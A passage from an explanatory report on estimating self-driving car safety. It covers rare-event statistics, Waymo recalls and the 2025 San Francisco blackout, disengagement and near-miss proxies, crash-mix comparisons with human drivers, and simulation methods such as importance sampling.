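The method assumes that the software and the mix of driving stay the same, both while the fleet collects the log and afterwards. Repairs break this assumption. If engineers repair each fault as soon as it appears, every kind of failure appears only once and the formula always gives 100%. A better measure is how many new kinds they have found per mile recently, because that is also the rate at which unseen faults are causing failures.

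Someone also has to decide what counts as one kind of failure. Driving into floodwater at night and driving into it at dawn could be one kind or two, and finer categories produce more one-offs. The operator has to notice every failure, including those nobody complains about. The failures must also be independent, because a single event that produced a thousand similar failures would increase *N* and make the unseen share look tiny. Even a good estimate gives only the share of failures that belong to unseen kinds, and those failures may be more harmful than the rest.

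### Why rare events are hard to learn from

The engineers in the example could repair any fault after seeing it once, which is optimistic for software that learns from data. Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that dangerous events are so uncommon that most driving data contains little information about them. They call this problem the "curse of rarity".

At each step of training, the computer averages over a batch of examples to estimate which direction of change in a neural network's weights would improve its score most, then adjusts the weights in that direction. Liu and Feng assume that only the safety-critical examples, a small fraction ρ of the total, contain useful information about safety. The contributions from ordinary driving average out to zero, but they still add noise.

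Under one further assumption, this noise provably makes the variance of the estimate at least 1/ρ times as large as it would be if the computer ignored the ordinary examples, where ρ is the fraction of examples that are critical. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger and the typical error at least a thousand times larger. At that rate, 99% of randomly drawn batches of 10,000 examples would contain no critical example.

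Liu and Feng also assume that ordinary examples change the weights about as much as critical ones do. They defend this mainly for the start of training, when the weights are still random. Later, a network that already handles ordinary driving well should get only small corrections from ordinary examples, so the factor of a million is probably too high for a mature system.

The natural remedy is to train on the critical examples alone, but someone has to find them first. Liu and Feng point out that training needs both crashes and near misses in which the car did the right thing, because otherwise the network has nothing to contrast with its mistakes. Much of the run-up to a recorded crash may also contain nothing worth learning.

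A separate difficulty, the "curse of dimensionality", makes this worse. A traffic scene depends on the weather, the light, the road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby. The number of combinations grows so quickly with each added factor that even a huge dataset covers them thinly.

### Exposure changes as the fleet grows

Operators keep adding new cities, road types and weather, which the discussion so far has left out. These new conditions can expose faults that never mattered before.

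In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing or under-represented in the training data, even if it is common in the world. His team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had no rain or construction zones. His other examples include ice cream trucks in winter, Halloween, and the chairs that people in some cities use to reserve parking spaces.

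Freeway driving recently produced a new kind of failure. In November 2025 Waymo started sending its cars onto freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and it added Miami in May 2026. By June 2026 Waymo was recalling nearly 3,900 cars because they could enter freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said one reason this could happen was that a car might put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

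Familiar conditions can also occur in unusual combinations. Suppose there are 30 conditions, such as low sun, a lane shift or a person holding a sign, and each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others. Any particular three occur together in about one moment in a million. But there are 4,060 possible sets of three, so the car encounters one of them in about one moment in 250.

Koopman gives the example of a pole, a stop sign and a pedestrian, all of which are in any good training set. If the sign is fixed to the ground and someone is resting a hand on the pole, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

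#### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather, and that no one was injured. Four months earlier, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo had already claimed more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving.

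Waymo wrote in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, but deep water can make a car lose control. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so outsiders can't tell whether the ADS estimated the depth incorrectly or estimated it correctly and continued anyway.

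The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This made the cars less likely to encounter floodwater but did not fix the fault. NHTSA listed the permanent remedy as still under development in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

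#### The officer who disappeared from view

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises Waymo's account, in the filing for recall 26E087, of a collision on 8 May 2026. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and one signalled a Waymo car to stop. The car stopped, but cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

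Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report from Austin that month that probably describes the same collision, although the day is redacted. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph, and an officer had directed the other car into the intersection. Tow trucks removed both cars, but Waymo reported no injuries.

Police officers, hand signals and passing traffic are all ordinary, but here the officer's instruction still applied after the officer had disappeared from view. An ADS that responds correctly to every officer it can see may still fail in this situation if it doesn't retain the instruction for long enough. The recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo completed the software update on 6 November (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway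 lanes, manual traffic control*).

### When the whole fleet meets the same problem

Cars with the same software share its faults, so an unusual event that affects a whole city can cause problems for hundreds of them within an hour.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune (2025) reported, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's ADS treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from remote assistance and waits for a reply before proceeding. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

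Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. Some signals had failed by noon, and the cars handled them for several hours without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and the remote agents fell behind. Some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo said that not all of these stops involved dark signals, since some cars were held up by traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

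Car behavior that is harmless in a small fleet can cause failures in a large one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 829 cars each request help about once an hour, and an agent needs 30 seconds to answer. About seven agents are busy on average, so a team of 20 seems more than enough. In a blackout, each car requests help again after every six minutes of driving. The 20 agents can answer 40 requests a minute, but the cars would send about 128 if none had to wait for an agent. The queue grows until a typical car waits about 14 minutes for each answer. With only 200 cars, the same 20 agents could keep up, and the cars would hardly wait.

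A problem like this may never appear in a small fleet, however many miles it drives. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they had worked well in smaller outages. Since the blackout, it has introduced alerts for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that a whole area has lost power.

Events like this also make failure statistics much less precise than they look. If the 1,593 stops were independent, the usual 95% margin on their rate would be about 5% either way. But most of them may have had a common cause, and there was only one blackout on this scale that day. When only one event occurs in a period, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 0.025 to 5.6 events per period, so the highest plausible rate is about 220 times the lowest.

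The same problem weakens a common argument for putting cars on the road before engineers have found every fault, which is that an operator can promise to investigate each near miss and repair the fault before it leads to a serious crash. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) points out that such an argument must account for "correlated activation of edge cases". If 500 cars meet the same new situation in one evening, the operator may have no time to learn from the first encounter.

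### Can more data and larger models shrink the tail?

The two-car example assumes that each fault needs its own repair. Supporters of learned driving systems would object that a single round of retraining may remove many related faults, because a network trained on many pedestrians can also recognise new ones.

Suppose the 10,000 faults fall into families of 100, and repairing one fault removes its whole family. There are then only 100 families, each causing a failure once per million miles. A million miles of driving and repairing would remove 63% of the failures instead of 1%, and five million miles would remove over 99%. With families of 10, the first million miles would remove about 10%. Much of the disagreement about the long tail is about how large these families are.

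Some of the best evidence for the optimistic side comes from Waymo's own researchers. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel, Ettinger and colleagues (2025) trained networks of different sizes on up to 500,000 hours of driving to predict how traffic would move and plan the car's own path. The error fell as a power law of the computing used in training, so each doubling cut it by about the same fraction. Larger training runs also gave better results in closed-loop tests, in which the network's decisions affect what happens next.

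Zheng, Xia and colleagues studied rare situations more directly in *Preliminary Investigation into Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024). They trained end-to-end networks on about 4 million examples of human driving, totalling over 30,000 hours, from 23 types of scenario. Adding a small amount of data from a rare type greatly improved performance on that type. With enough data, the networks also handled new combinations of scenes and actions, which is the kind of generalisation that was needed in the hand-signal crash.

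Developers are also trying to find rare cases more efficiently. Mobileye, which sells driving systems to carmakers, describes in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) how it uses generative AI to identify rare failures and produce targeted training for them. This is the company's account of its own tools, so it is weaker evidence than a measured fall in failures on the road.

Koopman thinks that handling enough of the edge cases is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all, because the world keeps changing and context matters so much. He thinks the industry has already conceded this by relying on remote assistants when the software is unsure. He also suspects that end-to-end networks can be hard to correct once they have learned a bad behavior, though he calls this speculation.

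The scaling results show that larger models and more data make better drivers on average, but an average can hide a lack of progress on rare cases. Suppose one test scene in 10,000 is a rare case, and a network fails half of the rare cases and 1% of the others. Its overall error rate is about 1.005%. If a larger network halves the errors in ordinary scenes but does no better on the rare ones, the overall rate falls to about 0.505%, almost the same as if it had halved the errors in every kind of scene.

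Small test sets can also miss rare failures. Zheng and colleagues used 100 scenarios for their closed-loop tests. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 100 independent tests is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, whereas the failures that matter here happen once in millions of miles.

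## What can be learned from disengagements, near misses and minor crashes?

A driverless fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before anyone could estimate that rate to within 20%. Engineers therefore also count more common events, such as test drivers taking over, hard stops and scraped bumpers. If a car has a near miss every 2,500 miles, estimating the near-miss rate to the same precision takes 240,000 miles, which 3,000 robotaxis can drive in 13 hours.

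The commoner event serves as a proxy for the rare one. To say anything about deaths, engineers also need a conversion factor:

death rate = proxy events per mile × deaths per proxy event

Researchers can estimate a fleet's death rate by multiplying its rate of near misses by the expected ratio of deaths to near misses. More driving makes the near-miss rate precise but does little for the ratio, which usually comes from human crash records or a statistical model. If the ratio is five times too low for a driverless fleet, the estimated death rate will also be five times too low, however many near misses the fleet has logged.

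### Disengagements

A disengagement happens when a human test driver takes over from the ADS, because the driver is worried or the ADS has detected a problem and handed back control. From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing on the state's public roads to report their disengagements and test miles every year. Claims Journal (2020) called the figures a selective snapshot, but also the only standardized measure available to the US public.

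Miles per disengagement became an informal way to rank companies. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog published these counts from the 2025 reports. The last column adds the range that chance alone would allow, at 95% confidence.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000–99,000 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 17,000–22,000 |
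| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570–740 |

The disengagement reports make Zoox's cars look three times as reliable as Waymo's. Chance can't explain the gap, but differences in what the companies test and report might. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams report different things. The California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out testing in other states and all driving under deployment permits, which cover commercial service.

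Suppose two companies run identical software that would make a test driver uneasy 100 times every 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and reports 100 disengagements over that distance. The other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, and reports five. The second company's figure looks 20 times better, although its software is the same and its testing is more dangerous.

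Zhao and colleagues say that treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it rewards companies for improving the rate without improving the car. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily or only because the ride is uncomfortable, and the log omits dangerous moments that had no consequences and that neither the driver nor the ADS noticed.

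The driver's alertness also changes as the software improves. In a hypothetical example, a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the test driver catches 95% of them. A better version makes one every 10,000 miles, but the driver has come to trust it and catches only half. Disengagements fall nineteenfold, from about one per 1,050 miles to one per 20,000, although mistakes have fallen only tenfold. The driver still misses one mistake per 20,000 miles, the same rate as before.

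Engineers can replay a disengagement in simulation without the human takeover to estimate what would have happened. They can use these replays to estimate a crash rate from a log of disengagements, but only for the events in the log. Zhao and colleagues still regard many disengagements as near misses worth studying, because a disengagement can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt.

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and no longer requires disengagement reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking among the new reporting measures. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old requirement "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies had made the same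 argument and collectively opposed expanding the old reports.

A company testing with a driver must now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. A company testing without a driver must report cars that become immobilized. The reports are monthly, and companies had 120 days from the rules' effective date to start collecting data for them. The narrower definition should remove much of the noise, but it still requires judgement. If every component works but the ADS misreads a scene, companies may disagree about whether that is a malfunction.

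### Extrapolating a falling rate

Disengagement rates tend to fall as companies test and repair their software. Analysts can extrapolate this trend with software reliability growth models, which they fit to the distances between past failures and use to predict the distance to the next one. Like the two-car example in the previous section, these models assume that engineers try to repair each fault when it appears.

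The models differ in how they expect the rate to fall. Two of the best known are

Goel–Okumoto: rate after *n* miles = *r*₀ exp(−*bn*)

Musa–Okumoto: rate after *n* miles = *r*₀ / (1 + *cn*)

where *r*₀ is the starting rate, and *b* and *c* set how quickly it falls. The Goel–Okumoto curve is what one would expect from a limited number of equally frequent faults, like those of the 10-fault car. The Musa–Okumoto curve flattens out, as it would if the remaining faults were increasingly rare.

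Suppose a car starts with one disengagement per 1,000 miles and improves to one per 5,000 after a million miles. The Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto curves can both fit those two points exactly. But at 5 million miles, Goel–Okumoto predicts one disengagement per 3.1 million miles, while Musa–Okumoto predicts one per 21,000, a rate about 150 times higher.

Zhao and colleagues tried such models on 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months of testing. The public data gave only monthly totals, so they placed each month's disengagements at random points in that month's miles, and repeated this to see how much the placement affected the results. They used a toolset of eight models to predict, after each disengagement, the distance to the next.

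The models disagreed, and Goel–Okumoto was the most optimistic of those shown. The researchers then checked how often past predictions had come true. If a model's "50% likely" forecasts were right only 35% of the time, for instance, the researchers could correct its later forecasts. This recalibration removed much of the disagreement. The best estimate was an even chance of driving 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. If the distances between disengagements follow an exponential distribution, that corresponds to an average of about 11,000 miles, which matches the figure Waymo gave in early 2019, according to Robohub.

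A forecast like this helps a company decide how many test drivers to hire or how many miles to schedule. Zhao and colleagues reject it as evidence of safety, even when the model's past predictions have been excellent. An update can make the car worse even when the overall trend is downward, and the prediction that matters for safety is the one made just after the latest update. If that update makes the car ten times worse, the model will keep predicting improvement until failures start occurring sooner than it predicted.

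Serious failures can be too rare to show in time that an update has made a fleet less safe. Suppose an update raises the fleet's death rate tenfold, from one per billion miles to one per 100 million. If the fleet drives 14 million miles a month, there is an 87% chance that nobody dies before the next monthly release replaces the update.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a growth model could still supply the starting belief for a conservative Bayesian calculation. The company would first have to remove unnecessary takeovers from its log and add the dangerous moments that drivers missed. It would also need evidence that the model's "99% confident" forecasts are right about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely checked.

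### Time to collision and hard braking

Near misses don't depend on a test driver's decision, so engineers can count them in driverless cars too. The usual measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. For one car following another,

time to collision = gap / closing speed

A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Analysts usually record the lowest value in each encounter and count the encounter as a near miss if that value is below a threshold, often around 1.5 seconds.

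Time to collision can miss obvious danger. A car following two metres behind a truck at exactly the same speed has an infinite time to collision because the gap isn't closing. The same value can also imply different risks for different drivers. An ADS that reacts in a fraction of a second may stop comfortably where a distracted human would crash, so a factor for converting near misses to crashes that is based on human driving may overstate the ADS's risk.

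Hard braking is easier to record because it can be measured without information about other road users. California's new rules define a reportable event as braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. The braking must also cut the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second (7 mph) and happen on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

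A hard stop can be a failure, such as braking for a shadow, or the right response to a child running into the road. The California DMV chose its threshold for reporting hard stops partly because counting appropriate manoeuvres might mislead the public about safety. It also dropped a proposal to make companies explain the cause of every event. Companies must still report what kind of object the automated driving system was braking for, its distance and the closing speed, which is enough to calculate the time to collision.

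The most dangerous failure may produce no braking event. If the ADS doesn't recognise a pedestrian, it may not brake, so a fleet that often failed in this way could still look safe if judged by its braking record.

### Extending near misses to crashes

Researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate crash rates from near misses without a conversion factor taken from human drivers. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The theory relies on a theorem that, for a very wide range of processes, the values beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution.

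Take a threshold of 1.5 seconds, and let *y* be how far below it the time to collision falls. A near miss with a lowest value of 1.1 seconds has *y* = 0.4, and a crash has *y* = 1.5. The formula for the share of near misses that go at least that far is

P(shortfall > *y*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is the scale, which describes how spread out the near misses are, and ξ is the shape, which describes how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−*y*/σ). When ξ is negative, the tail stops at *y* = σ/|ξ|, and worse events are impossible. Analysts estimate σ and ξ from the recorded near misses, then set *y* to 1.5 to get the share that would be crashes.

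Suppose a fleet logs 400 near misses in a million miles and the scale is 0.25 seconds. The predicted crash rate depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Share of near misses that become crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | no crashes possible |
| −0.1 | 1 in 9,500 | 24 million |
| 0 | 1 in 400 | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 110 | 275,000 |

In practice the analyst has to estimate both the shape and the scale, and a higher estimate of the shape tends to come with a lower estimate of the scale, which offsets part of the effect. If the true shape is zero, a crash rate estimated from 400 near misses has a 95% margin of error of nearly a factor of four in either direction. Counting crashes over the same million miles would be much less precise, because there might be only one.

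The threshold has to be strict enough to exclude ordinary driving, to which the theorem doesn't apply, but not so strict that few near misses remain. Traffic engineers have used the method mostly to compare places. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), for example, applies a related extreme value model to near misses along a whole road corridor.

The calculation assumes that crashes are an extreme form of the same process that produces near misses, so the factors that make a one-second gap rarer than a two-second gap also make a crash rarer than a one-second gap. This is plausible for human drivers who all brake a little too late. It is less plausible for an ADS, which may handle thousands of close encounters well and then fail completely in one because it hasn't detected the other road user.

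In the hand-signal collision of May 2026, for example, an obstruction hid the other vehicle, so the ADS had no shrinking gap to measure until that vehicle emerged.

Suppose that, per million miles, the fleet in the example has one crash that develops from an ordinary near miss and one caused by a failure to detect something. The model covers only the first kind, so it predicts one crash when the true number is two. Engineers then improve the car's ordinary driving until it has a tenth as many near misses, but they don't fix the detection fault. The prediction falls to 0.1 crashes per million miles and the true rate falls to 1.1, so the model is wrong by a factor of 11. More near-miss data would make the prediction more precise without correcting this error.

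### From minor crashes to deaths

Minor crashes at least involve real contact, and national statistics can be used to estimate deaths from injuries. In the United States in 2024, police-reported crashes killed one person for every 62 they injured. If that ratio also holds for driverless cars, a fleet that injures 80% fewer people per mile than human drivers should also kill 80% fewer per mile.

Results from Waymo's fleet suggest that such ratios don't carry over to driverless cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites a comparison by Kusano and colleagues covering 7.1 million driverless Waymo miles. The cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. If the ratio between the two had been the same as for human drivers, injury crashes would also have been 55% below the benchmark, and there would have been more than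 twice as many as were observed.

The same problem affects any prediction about deaths. Extrapolating from the national benchmark of 1.69 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles would give the fleet a rate of 0.76 if based on police-reported crashes, but 0.34 if based on injury crashes. Insurance claims show a smaller mismatch. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population.

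Driverless fleets have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Jang compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, which companies must report to federal regulators, with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times for every time it ran into another vehicle.

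These results warrant some caution. The preprint has one author, and Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes. A language model sorted the written reports into crash types, and its labels matched the federal data about 74% of the time where they could be checked. Correcting the model's known errors makes the difference larger for single-vehicle crashes, but the result for turning crashes is harder to check.

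An invented example shows how much the mix matters. Over the same distance, human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes and two driverless fleets have 200 each.

| Kind of injury crash | Deaths per 1,000 such crashes | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 2 | 400 | 150 | 60 |
| Turning across another vehicle's path | 10 | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Single-vehicle | 60 | 200 | 10 | 100 |
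| All injury crashes | – | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Deaths predicted by the human ratio | – | 16.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Deaths given the actual mix | – | 16.8 | 1.3 | 6.5 |

The fixed ratio predicts 80% fewer deaths for both fleets. Fleet A, with a high share of rear-end crashes, would actually have 92% fewer. Fleet B has a fault that sometimes sends a car off the road at high speed, and would have only 61% fewer.

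Applying a separate ratio to each kind of crash would fix this example, but real crashes of the same kind also differ between driverless and human-driven cars. Jang found that in collisions between two vehicles travelling straight on crossing paths, the driverless car was stationary in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for a human-driven vehicle in the same position. A crash with a stationary car is likely to be milder than the average for human drivers.

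Many driverless cars are also empty when they crash. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars. The driverless injury rate was 14% when the car was empty and 44% when it carried passengers. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. That part comes from how operators use the cars and would shrink if they ran fewer empty trips.

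Even the count of minor crashes can mislead, because researchers often treat a crash as serious if a vehicle was towed, and operators tow any driverless car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In the federal reports, Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Counting every tow made the share of crashes that happened while reversing look ten times as large as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

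### Testing a proxy on a driverless fleet

The direct way to validate a proxy is to measure it in a driverless fleet, use it to predict the number of injury crashes over the following months, and compare the prediction with the actual number. There appears to be no such test published in 2025 or 2026. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) examines hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on individual stretches of road. Such a link can help a city find dangerous junctions, but it doesn't show that a new software version with less hard braking will injure fewer people.

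Outsiders would struggle to run the test. Companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not their miles, and Waymo is unusual in publishing its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Companies mostly keep private their records of near misses and braking events that fall outside California's reporting rules.

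Even an operator with all the data would have few injury crashes against which to test a proxy such as near misses. Suppose 3,000 cars drive 164 million miles a year, with an injury crash rate 80% below the national benchmark of 93 vehicles in injury crashes per 100 million miles. They would be in about 31 injury crashes a year, or 2.5 per monthly software release. A release that doubled the risk would raise that to about five, but chance alone would produce five or more in about 11% of normal months. The operator would have to pool data from many releases or several cities to learn whether the proxy predicts injury crashes. With the same 80% reduction in fatal crashes, the whole fleet would be in one about every two years.

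## How far can simulation replace road miles?

A car's driving software can cover far more miles in simulation than any fleet could drive, and nobody gets hurt when it fails. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, put Waymo's total at 15 billion simulated miles, more than the 11 billion road miles Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to prove that its death rate is 20% below that of human drivers.

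Simulated miles are evidence of how reliable a car would be on the road only if the simulated car fails about as often as the real one would. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo took the position that neither simulation nor real driving is enough by itself to decide whether a system is ready.

### Replaying recorded drives

The simplest use of simulation is log replay. Engineers run a new software version on sensor recordings from a real drive and compare its output with the old version's. If the old version failed to detect a cyclist for half a second, they can check whether the new one does too. This works well for perception software because the recordings are real.

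Replaying a recorded drive to test new software is unreliable when the new version would have driven differently. The recordings show the street only from where the logged car was, so if the simulated car brakes and falls 10 metres behind that position, its camera images come from the wrong place. Other road users also repeat their recorded movements, whatever the simulated car does.

Suppose the logged car was travelling at 10 metres per second (22 mph), with another car 12 metres behind it at the same speed. In the simulation, the new version of the software brakes at 4 metres per second squared for a pedestrian who might step out. The car behind repeats its recorded motion without braking and hits the first car after about 2.4 seconds, at an impact speed of almost 10 metres per second. A real driver who reacted after 1.5 seconds and braked at 6 metres per second squared would have stopped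 about a metre short, so the simulated crash happens only because the replayed car can't react.

A replay can also hide a crash. For example, a recorded driver may have slowed down because the logged car was edging out of a side street. If a new version of the software pulls out without warning, the recorded driver will still slow down in the replay, though a real driver might not brake in time.

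Engineers therefore also have to simulate the other road users. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo did this for disengagements. The simulation started with the car's position and speed just before the test driver took over, and the software drove on using the recorded sensor data. Waymo then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with any other road user's recorded position. Where other road users would probably have reacted, Waymo modelled their behaviour too.

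These simulations more than doubled the number of contacts in Waymo's record for 2019. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that the company counted 47 contacts in 6.1 million miles, 18 actual and 29 simulated. The actual contacts alone give one per 340,000 miles, and all 47 give one per 130,000. The second figure is the fairer estimate of how the software would have done alone, because it includes contacts that the simulations predicted would have happened if test drivers hadn't stepped in. But it depends partly on Waymo's model of how other people react.

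### From one scene to many

Once the other road users in a simulation can react, engineers can turn one recorded near miss into thousands of tests by varying the scene. They might move a cyclist a metre to the left, make an oncoming car 5 mph faster, or try both at dusk.

Simulation can also test set scenarios. Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover thousands of situations that would probably need urgent braking or steering, drawn from crash databases, studies of everyday driving and the company's own road tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) argues that such tests must simulate perception realistically. Some earlier methods ignored perception or applied a single correction factor for it. If the simulator gives the planner a perfect list of objects, the test can't reveal crashes that would happen because the cameras missed a pedestrian.

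A set scenario measures only how often the ADS fails once a situation has arisen, so engineers also need to know how often that situation arises on the road. For example, if another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles and the ADS crashes in 2 of every 1,000 such cut-ins, it would have one cut-in crash per 5 million miles.

Measuring this rate to within 20% by driving alone would take about 96 crashes, or 480 million miles. The alternative is to measure how often cut-ins happen on the road and use simulation to measure how often they lead to crashes. Recording 96 cut-ins takes about a million road miles, and producing 96 crashes takes about 48,000 simulated cut-ins. The combined margin of error is wider, at about 28%, but the road miles fall by a factor of 500.

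This saving is the best reason to use simulation, but it depends on the simulated fraction being right. If low sun sometimes hides the other car from the real cameras, the true figure might be 10 crashes in 1,000 cut-ins. An estimate from a simulator without glare would then be a fifth of the true figure, and running another million simulated tests would not reveal the error.

Some test systems search for failures instead of measuring how often they happen. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that mixes virtual and physical vehicles and makes the surrounding traffic more aggressive when the car under test copes well. This can expose a car's limits quickly, but the number of crashes depends on how aggressive the traffic becomes, so it doesn't measure how often the car would crash in ordinary driving.

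### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, engineers deliberately make dangerous situations more common in tests than they are on the road. If they know how much more common, they can estimate the failure rate in ordinary driving.

Let *x* stand for everything that varies in one simulated run, such as the starting positions and what each driver does. Let *p*(*x*) be the natural probability of *x*, and let *A*(*x*) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a crash in a run is

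P(crash) = Σ *p*(*x*) *A*(*x*)

where Σ means the sum over all possible runs. The plain method draws runs from *p* and counts the crashes. As with road deaths, the precision depends on the count, and a standard error of 10% (about half the 95% margin) takes 100 crashes. For an event with a probability of one in a million per run, that means 100 million runs.

Now suppose the engineers draw their runs from a different distribution *q*, which makes dangerous situations more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

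P(crash) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *A*(*x*)

So they can draw scenarios from *q*, count each crash as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a crash, and get the right answer on average. If *q* raises the crash probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, and every crash has the same weight, each counts as 0.0001 of a crash. Then 10,000 runs produce about 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million, with the same 10% error.

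In traffic, the weight is the product of the probability ratios for each successive decision. A simulated driver might cut in, with a probability of 0.001 naturally and 0.1 under *q*, and then brake hard, with a probability of 0.02 naturally and 0.5 under *q*. If a crash follows, it counts as (0.001/0.1) × (0.02/0.5), or 0.0004 of a crash.

#### How a bad choice of *q* hides a failure

The engineers have to guess in advance which situations are dangerous for this car. Suppose half of the one-in-a-million risk comes from cut-ins and half from pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans, but the engineers think only of cut-ins. Their *q* makes cut-in crashes occur in one in a hundred runs but samples the pedestrian crashes at a tenth of their natural frequency.

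In 10,000 runs, the engineers will see about 100 cut-in crashes and almost certainly no pedestrian crashes. Their estimate will be one in 2 million, half the true value, with an apparent error of only 10%. About one set of 10,000 runs in every 2,000 will include a pedestrian crash, whose weight of 10 will push the estimate up to about one in a thousand. The method is correct on average, but nearly every engineer who uses it once will get about half the true value.

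If *q* never samples the pedestrian, the estimate will stay at half the true value however many runs it uses. To avoid this error, *q*(*x*) must be above zero wherever a crash could happen in natural driving.

A common safeguard is to mix the two distributions, for instance by drawing half the decisions from *p* and half from *q*. No decision can then have a weight above 2. In the example, this would prevent the jump to one in a thousand. But a pedestrian crash would appear only about once in 3.6 million runs, so 10,000 runs would still almost certainly miss it.

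### Traffic trained to cause crashes

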